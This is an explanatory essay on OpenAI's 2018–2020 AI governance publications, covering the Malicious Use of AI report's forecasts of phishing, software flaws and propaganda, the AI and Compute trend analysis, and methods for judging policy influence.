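# OpenAI's policy research of 2018–2020 and its influence on AI governance

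## What was OpenAI's policy research, and how can its influence be judged?

Between 2018 and 2020, staff at OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, published five works relevant to AI governance, often with co-authors at universities and research institutes. The works covered the misuse of AI, the growth of the computing power used to train it, cooperation between the companies that build it, the release of powerful models, and ways of checking what companies claim about their systems. Some of these ideas have since appeared in laws and company practice. It is harder to establish whether the works were responsible, because other people were proposing similar things in the same years.

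### OpenAI between 2018 and 2020

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 (OpenAI, *Our structure*) and was still one in early 2018. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, describes it as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company". Its stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would benefit everyone. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

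The nonprofit form did not last, mainly because of the cost of computing. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI was at a disadvantage against corporate laboratories, many of which belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time. Elon Musk, the biggest initial donor, had also reduced his commitment and left the board in early 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors but limited their returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the sum invested, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Four months later Microsoft put in $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its technology. (Since October 2025 the for-profit arm has been a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty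 to pursue a stated mission alongside profit.)

OpenAI's staff helped write two of the five works while it was a nonprofit with no investors to repay. The other three appeared after OpenAI had created its capped-profit company, when any advice about how the industry should behave was also advice about OpenAI's own business.

### The Charter and its sentence about publishing

OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page statement of its principles, on 9 April 2018, according to Timelines Wiki. The Charter has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. In it, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity, promised in some circumstances to stop competing with a rival and help it, and argued that it had to work at the front of the field because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The Charter still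 applied after the nonprofit phase, when investors and employees of OpenAI LP had to sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their own financial stake.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The works described here are examples of that research.

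A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word in a real passage, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts each number slightly to make that word more likely. To write text, the trained model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process. GPT-2, the OpenAI language model central to much of this history, had 1.5 billion of these numbers and was trained on the text of 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

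Training a model produces numbers called weights, and this takes a vast amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of operations, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. OpenAI's researchers often used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It equals 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Copying the weights, by contrast, costs almost nothing, because they are a file. Anyone with the file can run the model without asking its maker, and can train it further on other text to change how it behaves. Once the file is public, the maker cannot undo the release.

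AI researchers nevertheless routinely share such files. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with members of the field, explains that the code and weights are the best description of an experiment, and that other scientists need them to check that a model performs as its makers report. As a result, in Shevlane's account, some of the world's most advanced AI systems spread as by-products of ordinary science. A laboratory that withholds its weights for fear of misuse therefore goes against what its profession expects.

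In February 2019, ten months after the Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, and it quoted the Charter's prediction when it gave its reasons. Not everything OpenAI later withheld necessarily fulfilled that prediction, though. A company that licenses its models has a commercial motive to keep the weights to itself, whatever it believes about safety, and from July 2019 OpenAI was planning to license its models.

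### The people

Jack Clark was the public face of the policy work. Clark was Strategy and Communications Director at the time of the congressional testimony and Policy Director by February 2019. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview from the day of the GPT-2 announcement, Clark estimated spending "maybe half" of working time talking to people outside OpenAI, chiefly to explain technical trends to policymakers. Clark credited colleagues Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell with producing many of the fundamental ideas.

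Brundage, who had come from Oxford, was a research scientist on the policy team (Weights & Biases, *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*). Askell was the lead author of the paper on cooperation. Irene Solaiman led the report on the release of GPT-2, and Gretchen Krueger worked on that report and on the later one about checking companies' claims. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote the cooperation paper while at OpenAI, and by 2020 she also had a post at the University of Toronto. Cullen O'Keefe, a Harvard law graduate, joined the policy team as a research scientist in August 2019. The group was small, as was OpenAI LP, which had around 100 employees in March 2019, divided between capabilities, safety and policy.

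### The five works

The label "OpenAI's policy research" gives OpenAI too much credit for some of these works. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. The report lists only three of them at OpenAI: Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. Brundage, the lead author, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin was at Cambridge. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) likewise describes the paper as "co-authored".

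OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) was produced entirely in-house, though not strictly by the policy team. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) attributes it to Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who thanked Clark and Page for their help. *AI and compute* belongs here because policymakers later made use of its subject, and because it ends by appealing for foresight in policymaking.

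*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) was also OpenAI's own work, as all three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation. The GPT-2 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), was partly OpenAI's own work. It had nine authors at OpenAI and six elsewhere, and it describes release decisions that OpenAI made.

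*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) was the last work and the largest collaboration. It has 59 authors, ten of whom were at OpenAI. Five shared the lead equally, two of whom, Brundage and Krueger, were OpenAI staff. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with everything in the report, except for those five.

| Date | Work | Authors | Own or joint | Subject |
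|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Brundage and colleagues (26) | Joint, with research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a think tank) and others | How attackers could use AI within about five years, and what to do about it |
| May 2018 | *AI and compute* | Amodei and Hernandez, for OpenAI | OpenAI's own | The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012 |
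| July 2019 | *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* | Askell and colleagues (3) | OpenAI's own | Competition may lead companies to spend too little on safety, and some conditions make cooperation likelier |
| August 2019, updated November 2019 | *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* | Solaiman and colleagues (15) | Led by OpenAI, with co-authors from Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, Harvard and Politiwatch | What OpenAI learned from publishing GPT-2 in steps, from the smallest version to the largest |
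| April 2020 | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | Brundage and colleagues (59) | Joint, across 30 affiliations including Cambridge, the Montreal institute Mila, Google and the Partnership on AI | Ten recommendations for making companies' claims about AI easier to check |

### Three tests of influence

**Is there a documented link?** The clearest evidence of influence is a later law, policy or paper that cites the earlier work, or a participant's account of where an idea came from. The link from the Charter to GPT-2 is well documented, because OpenAI quoted the Charter when it announced GPT-2. Other links are harder to judge. For example, in *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2 was "misplaced" but led the company to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from their use. As chief executive, he is well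 placed to know, but he was writing seven years later and defending the strategy whose origin he was describing.

A citation can be weak evidence of influence. Clark, who co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, cited it to Congress within two months of its publication. This shows that legislators had the chance to read the report, but not that any of them acted on it. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page on the report mentions coverage by hundreds of news providers, but press attention is even weaker evidence, since a report can be briefly famous without changing anything.

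**Did the same people carry the idea into a new post?** Ideas often move between institutions with staff, so no citation records the transfer. Brundage co-wrote the misuse report of February 2018, which suggested that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks of their work before publishing it. A year later he was at OpenAI, where he co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. He could therefore have brought the idea with him and argued for it there. But this probably overstates the effect of his move, since Clark, Page and Amodei had endorsed the same suggestion at OpenAI while he was still at Oxford, and organisations tend to hire people they already agree with.

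**Did the idea have other sources that would have produced the same result?** This is the most demanding test, and the one that enthusiasts for a piece of research are most likely to skip. Brundage and colleagues listed as predecessors a congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report, all of which had raised the malicious use of AI, and a 2017 study that covered similar ground with more attention to US national security. They also took several proposals from computer security, including red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. An AI company that uses red teams today could have learned the practice from Brundage and colleagues or from its own security engineers.

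A paper can come before a policy without having influenced it. Suppose that an engineer publishes a paper in March calling for a barrier at a town's level crossing, and the council builds one in September. But the council's minutes show that the railway's insurer had threatened a year earlier to withdraw its cover unless the town put up a barrier, and no councillor had heard of the paper. The council would have built the barrier in September even if the engineer had written nothing.

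If the council instead had to build something and copied the engineer's drawings, the paper would not be the reason a barrier was built, but it would have determined the barrier's height and hinge. AI policy leaves a good deal of room for this narrower kind of influence. Governments might well have regulated AI without any of the five works, yet still have taken a unit of measurement or a procedure from one of them.

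Any claim that the research influenced a later rule is a judgement of likelihood, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. The case for influence is weak if several independent groups were already pressing for the same measure. It is stronger if the rule shares an unusual feature with the research that the rule's drafters were unlikely to have found elsewhere.

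## What did the Malicious Use of AI report predict, and was it right?

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, and make some new ones possible. By late 2026, good evidence supported their predictions about the discovery of software flaws, and some evidence supported those about fraud. Propagandists also adopted AI, as the report predicted, although several of the campaigns that OpenAI has exposed reached few people. The forecasts about drones and robots are harder to judge.

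### The workshop and the report's scope

Brundage and Avin chaired the Oxford workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", on 19 and 20 February 2017. After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, the participants split into groups to discuss possible attacks and then defences. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the notes and further research, and sent it round for comment.

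Brundage and colleagues counted as malicious any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", so they excluded accidental harms such as biased algorithms. They also set aside indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and the danger that competing groups would neglect safety, which Askell and colleagues examined the following year. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

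The Malicious Use of AI report sorted attacks into three domains. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure, for instance with drones. Political security concerns a society's ability to discuss issues truthfully and freely and to carry out policy legitimately, which both propaganda and state surveillance can threaten.

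### How the properties of AI change attacks

The forecasts rest on six properties of AI systems:

| Property | What the authors meant by it | Consequence for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | The same ability serves good and bad ends. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it. | Researchers may be unable to avoid producing work that others can misuse. |
| Efficiency and scalability | A trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and extra copies do more of it. | An attacker gets more attacks from the same labour. |
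| Capability beyond the human level | For many tasks there is no reason to think human performance is the ceiling. | Some attacks become feasible that no person could manage, such as steering every drone in a swarm. |
| Anonymity and psychological distance | The attacker need not be present or look at the victim. | Attackers run less risk of capture and may feel less reluctance. |
| Rapid diffusion | Other people often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. | More people can attack. |
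| Unsolved vulnerabilities | AI systems fail in ways people do not. Changing a few pixels can make one misread a stop sign. | Defenders who adopt AI give attackers something new to exploit. |

The Malicious Use of AI report predicted, based on these properties, that existing threats would expand, new threats would appear, and the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI.

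The report's most developed example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over information or money with a message that appears to come from a trustworthy sender. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one person's work and friends, then writes a message that this particular person is likely to believe.

Attackers used to choose between reaching many people and being convincing, and automation weakens that trade-off. In an example with invented figures, a criminal has 100 hours. Sending one identical message to 100,000 people takes almost no time, and if one recipient in 10,000 falls for it, there are ten victims. A tailored message takes two hours, so the criminal can write 50, and if one in five succeeds, there are also ten victims. If a program could research and write tailored messages to all 100,000 people, there would be 1,000 victims even if it did the job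 so badly that only one message in 100 succeeded.

This is mainly an expansion of an existing threat. People without the skill to write a convincing message can now send one, perhaps in a language they do not speak, and attackers can target people who would not have been worth two hours' work. Telephoning an employee in a synthetic version of their manager's voice is a new threat, since few people can mimic a voice that well. The typical attack also changes. A larger share of phishing is tailored, the software can select victims by wealth or employer, and the attacker can adjust a message until it gets past the recipient's AI-based filter. Researchers had already made malicious PDF files that evaded a machine-learning detector.

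Much of this was extrapolation in 2018. The security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tailored tweets whose links got a high click rate, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack by real criminals that used AI. They cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected such an attack within a year.

### The recommendations and the question about publishing

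The four main recommendations were so general that it is hard to imagine anyone opposing them or to tell whether anyone has carried them out. The first was that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. The second was that AI researchers should take dual use seriously, let it affect what they work on, and alert the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application. The third was that the field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of dual use, above all computer security. The fourth was that a wider range of people should join the discussion. The Malicious Use of AI report said that it aimed to point to areas for investigation and that specific proposals might not prove viable.

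The report's research priorities were more substantive. It listed several practices to learn from computer security: red teaming (later sections cover its use in practice), private reporting of flaws in AI systems, secure chips, and formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended. Many workshop participants doubted that formal verification could cope with complex AI systems. To promote a culture of responsibility, the report listed ethics teaching, standards and protection for whistleblowers. Its technical and policy solutions included privacy tools and monitoring inputs to AI such as computing hardware, much as nuclear material is monitored.

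The remaining priority was openness. The Malicious Use of AI report discussed whether it might be right to delay publishing some findings, or not to publish them at all. It left that question open but described how laboratories might publish in part. They could release anything from a vague description of a result, through an outline of the method, to source code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less a laboratory releases, the more skill and computing power an outsider needs to reproduce the result, which slows both criminals and legitimate users. A laboratory could therefore assess the risk of each sensitive result before publication and decide how much to release. It could also share the result only with trusted organisations.

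Another option was "central access", in which the developer keeps a system on its own computers, limits how fast customers can use it, and forbids misuse in its terms of use. This is an early description of what others later called structured access.

### Fraud and software flaws

*The Malicious Use of AI* covered the five years to early 2023. OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse of its models about a year after that, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can therefore show whether the predictions were right about the direction of change, but it is of little use for judging their timing.

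The Malicious Use of AI report's prediction about fraud and phishing was right in direction. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that had tried to use AI to work more efficiently and without errors, and a group of Chinese-language accounts that had asked ChatGPT for help with phishing. The June 2025 edition included fake job schemes and another likely scam from Cambodia, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added romance scams. In the October report, OpenAI found that such groups were fitting AI into their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. This supports the prediction that existing threats would expand more than it supports the prediction that new ones would appear. Case studies cannot show how much fraud AI has added, because a criminal who uses ChatGPT to correct the grammar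 of a message might have sent it anyway.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to speed up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Organisations record newly disclosed flaws under public identifiers called CVEs. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news report, says one tracker had counted 97,664 for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck, which counts slightly differently, had passed 100,000 the day before. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

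The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown about as fast as the total. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share has stayed stable. Because the total has doubled, that share implies roughly 1,370 exploited flaws on the 2026 count, against 670 the year before. Google uses a much narrower count but also found a rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that the company's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

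The 1.4% needs to be read with care. The maintainers of Zero Day Clock, a public tally of flaws, decline to divide exploited flaws by recorded ones. More organisations can now issue identifiers, so the number of records would have grown somewhat even if nobody had found flaws any faster. The number of exploited flaws is also uncertain, because it depends on who is looking for attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) described how VulnCheck set up decoy copies of a medical records system with newly disclosed flaws. Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their receiving identifiers, yet none of that system's flaws appeared on the US government's list of exploited ones.

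So far AI seems to have helped the people who look for software flaws more than the people who exploit them, a view a VulnCheck researcher took in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). But in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google announced that it had for the first time seen an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit, one for a flaw the software's maker did not yet know about, that it believed AI had helped to develop. In Greig's account, Google's researchers attributed most of the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning disclosed flaws into working attacks. The attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch to find what changed. Many organisations take weeks to install patches, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the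 security company Rapid7's figures for how little time they have.

One fictional scenario in the 2018 report closely resembles these events. In it, AI-assisted searching for software flaws first strengthens large companies and some governments. After a year or two, criminals adopt the same methods and release ransomware called WannaLaugh, which charges tens of millions of people €300 each to recover their data. The emergency countermeasures then break millions more devices. No attack like WannaLaugh had appeared by November 2026, but *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) described signs that hurried patching was breaking systems. Microsoft had fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July, and Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator all had outages within one week in November.

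The *Malicious Use of AI* report also listed "model extraction", in which an attacker sends a remote AI system many inputs and works out its parameters from the outputs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, described a similar attack. The operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, which can help someone train a rival model with similar abilities without obtaining the original's parameters.

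### Propaganda and surveillance

Brundage and colleagues imagined personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts, faked videos of political leaders, and floods of automated posts that would drown out accurate information. They were less sure that any of it would persuade people, and wrote that it was unclear how successfully political bots shaped opinion.

Later evidence has supported their caution. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) concluded that the groups it had banned had gained no significant audience through its services. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, explained in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI increases the volume of material and improves translation, but operators still need a way to reach people who will believe it. In 2026, OpenAI likewise found no evidence that a Chinese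 campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel, that seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 was more successful. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the group ran a sham think tank in Latin America. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, higher than any other it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to produce propaganda. The think tank's local employees apparently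 did not know that they were working for Russians. An Iranian group exposed at the same time had placed almost 100 articles under false names. Both operations got their reach by deceiving employees or editors, an old technique, and used AI for part of the office work.

These findings come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting that its products do little harm and can observe only what happens on its own service. It has acknowledged that operators often use several companies' models. An operator who runs a freely available model on private computers would not appear in its records.

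This blind spot is worst for surveillance, which the report described as most serious in authoritarian states. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described an apparent surveillance operation, seemingly from China, that had used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American laboratory. This is consistent with the forecast, but a government with its own models doesn't need an American chatbot, so a single case on OpenAI's service is almost no evidence of how common the practice is.

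### Drones and robots

The physical scenarios included a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a German ministry, recognises the finance minister's face and explodes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with human-controlled drones. They predicted that autonomy would let one person do more damage from further away, and that defences would lag because they were expensive and would protect only obvious targets such as airports.

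Company threat reports cannot test this, since an autonomous weapon carries its own software and its owner needs no chatbot account. Small drones have since become a central weapon in the war between Russia and Ukraine. That bears out what the report said about cheap, widely available hardware, but it is weaker support for the report's scenarios, which mostly concerned terrorists and assassins rather than armies.

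### What the report missed

The Malicious Use of AI report devotes one paragraph to sexual deepfakes, which put a real person's face into a pornographic video. These had begun to spread in late 2017, while the report was still being written. The report treats them as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and as evidence that websites could slow the spread of a technique by cracking down on it. It does not discuss the harm to the people shown, although humiliating someone with a fake video fits its definition of malicious use.

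The Malicious Use of AI report uses biology only as a source of models for how AI researchers might govern themselves. Its examples are the debate about publishing research that makes viruses more dangerous and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. The report does not consider that an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon.

The Malicious Use of AI report also contains little to suggest that the main tool for misuse would be a general-purpose assistant. Most of its examples involve a separate system for each job, such as recognising faces, imitating voices or finding flaws. The people in OpenAI's case studies used the same product as everyone else, often for writing and translation. This makes misuse harder to spot, because a request to polish a business letter looks much the same whether or not the business is a fraud.

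### Objections in 2018

Press coverage made the report sound more apocalyptic than it was. Cafolla's article in the magazine Dazed had a headline about how AI "could destroy all of humanity", which is not among the report's scenarios. Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* was closer to the text, but gave the horizon as five to ten years. The institutions behind the report were partly responsible. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred to rogue states and terrorists in "the coming decade". The report itself presented its scenarios as illustrations, and warned that some might never happen or might prove technically impossible within five years.

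Some workshop participants raised a more substantial objection. They thought the greatest danger from AI was the concentration of power in the organisations that controlled it. Brundage and colleagues replied that they had chosen to study direct misuse and leave systemic threats for other work. That is a fair way to limit a report, but it leaves the problem unresolved, because central access gives more power to whoever runs the service. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this and listed misuse by the provider among the risks.

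The Malicious Use of AI report also anticipated the objection that restricting publication would hold back good research and give companies an excuse for secrecy. It said that any restrictions should take into account the benefits of openness, that concerns about misuse should never be used to hide commercial motives, and that anyone who withheld work should publish their reasons so that others could judge them. The last condition is a useful standard for judging OpenAI, which later sold access to models without releasing their weights.

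### What followed from it

AI companies now have usage policies that forbid fraud, hacking and covert propaganda, and OpenAI and Google regularly publish details of the violators they find. Both practices resemble the report's central-access proposal, in which the provider sets terms and watches for abuse.

The documented link, however, is thin. OpenAI has named several of its threat reports *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which is close to the 2018 title, but anyone might choose such ordinary words. The shared staff are stronger evidence. Besides Brundage and the three co-authors already at OpenAI, Askell had attended the workshop before joining the company. OpenAI therefore had staff who knew the proposals well when it began selling access to its models. On the other hand, Nimmo, who has often spoken for the threat reports, had previously investigated influence operations at Meta.

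AI companies would probably have written usage policies and threat reports without the Malicious Use of AI report. It cited a paper on covert propaganda that Facebook's security staff had published in 2017, so a technology company was already reporting on such operations. It also observed that cloud providers could use their terms of service against malicious customers, and that companies were increasingly selling AI through central services. The report's question about delaying publication is more likely to have had influence, since OpenAI faced it a year later when deciding how much of GPT-2 to release.

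## How did "AI and Compute" measure the growth of AI training, and did the trend last?

In OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published on 16 May 2018, Amodei and Hernandez estimated that the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Since the period they studied, training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year instead of more than tenfold. AI has still improved quickly, partly because researchers have learned to get the same results with less compute.

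### Estimating the compute behind a model

Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used to train a single model. OpenAI considered this a better guide to the power of the best models than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre. The two researchers chose 15 results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

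These criteria suit a study of the largest experiments, but they leave out important ones that used little compute, some of which OpenAI listed in an appendix. The Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train for the June 2017 paper that introduced it. The largest system in the study used about 20,000 times as much. The 3.4-month figure therefore applies to the largest training runs rather than to typical projects.

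Amodei and Hernandez had two ways of making an estimate. One was to count operations. During training, a network first processes an example to produce an answer (the forward pass), and then works out how to adjust each of its weights (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so each example costs as much as three forward passes. Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, which counts as two operations. This gives the formula:

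training compute = (multiply-and-add steps per forward pass) × 2 × 3 × (number of examples) × (passes through the data)

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps for one image. Its makers trained it on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times:

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

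Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 turns this into about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gives 0.0054, presumably because it rounded the inputs when it printed them.

The other way was to multiply the power of the hardware by the training time and by the share of that power in actual use. AlexNet's makers reported training it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each capable of at most 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed, partly because they have to wait for data, so OpenAI usually assumed that they managed a third of it:

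2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two estimates for AlexNet differ by less than a tenth, but the methods agreed less closely elsewhere. For a Google project that used AI to design neural networks, counting operations gave 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 31. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, but at least one was less certain than that. The published details of Google's translation system described a smaller training run than the one used for the finished product, so Amodei and Hernandez multiplied their result by about 32 to account for the difference.

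### A 300,000-fold increase

The largest system was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives its training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. This is about 320,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim of a more than 300,000-fold increase.

The 3.4-month doubling time is consistent with the 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. An increase of that size takes about 18.2 doublings, or about 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later. The 3.4 months comes from a line fitted through all 15 systems, so the match also means that the first and last systems lie close to that line.

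Errors in the individual estimates have little effect on the doubling time. If OpenAI had underestimated AlexNet's compute by a factor of three and overestimated AlphaGo Zero's by the same factor, the true increase would be about 33,000-fold, or 15 doublings in 62 months, so the doubling time would still be only 4.1 months.

OpenAI later corrected the text. The original wording, which AI Impacts preserved, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, although the fitted line in the chart doubled every 3.43 months. It also compared the trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, using an 18-month doubling period, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase. The current version gives 3.4 months for AI, two years for Moore's law and a 7-fold increase. The change to the Moore's law figures makes the growth of AI training look slightly more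 exceptional, but neither correction changes the finding.

In November 2019 OpenAI added data on systems from 1959 to 2012. Their training compute had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, and AI's booms and downturns had hardly affected the trend. The estimates for these older systems are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. In the same addendum, OpenAI suggested that governments consider more funding for academic AI research, since some of it was becoming too expensive for universities. *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times* (2019), an article in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that the chart still left out prominent recent systems, including OpenAI's own GPT-2. Readers in late 2019 therefore could not tell from the chart whether the faster growth since 2012 was continuing.

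### Who would pay, and for how much progress?

Better chips accounted for only part of the growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the systems in the study trained on one to eight graphics chips, and over the next two years the large ones used 10 to 100. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit this growth but thought the trend could last several more years. It believed that the largest runs used hardware worth only millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

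Carey estimated how many years the trend could last. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so spending had to grow almost as fast as compute. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million. He set a ceiling of $20 billion for companies, about what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year, and $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of national income, the share spent on the Manhattan Project. On these assumptions, companies could sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for five or six. (These periods are a few months too long because of an error in converting growth rates.) Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years, which led to Carey's overall range of 3.5 to 10 years.

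Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction, and it turned out to be wrong. The trend broke down while the largest training runs still cost something like AlphaGo Zero's $10 million, a tiny fraction of Carey's $20 billion ceiling. Carey had warned that the ceilings were upper limits and that growth might stop sooner if the research proved less profitable than expected.

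Carey also calculated that the trend, if it continued, would within 3.5 years pass the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. On a middling estimate of the arithmetic involved, this milestone was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so AI developers nearly reached the milestone after seven years. Carey thought that a system trained with that much compute might match an adult's abilities only if its learning algorithm were as efficient as the brain's, and did not predict that it would be.

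In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel argued that the rapid growth in compute could equally be bad news for AI progress. Most readers, and OpenAI itself, had taken it as a reason to expect much more powerful systems soon. But people already knew roughly how far AI had come since 2012, so if that progress had taken far more compute than they realised, compute was less productive than they had thought.

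Someone who assumed that training compute had followed Moore's law would think it had grown 7-fold, slightly less than one tenfold increase. If they then learned that the same progress had taken a 300,000-fold increase, or about five and a half tenfold increases, they should conclude that each tenfold increase produced less than a sixth of the progress they had believed. Because growth that fast cannot last, they should also expect progress to slow. Garfinkel noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat fast-rising research costs as a reason for pessimism.

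There are two objections to this argument. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from 2019, treated capability as the product of compute and the quality of algorithms. Garfinkel had held capability fixed, so a higher figure for compute meant worse algorithms. But nobody can measure capability precisely, so the higher figure could instead mean that the systems were more capable than they seemed. The second objection, which Garfinkel had already considered, is that progress might jump once training compute passed some threshold, such as the human brain's. Faster growth would then make the jump come sooner, though Garfinkel thought it very hard to make a convincing case for any particular threshold.

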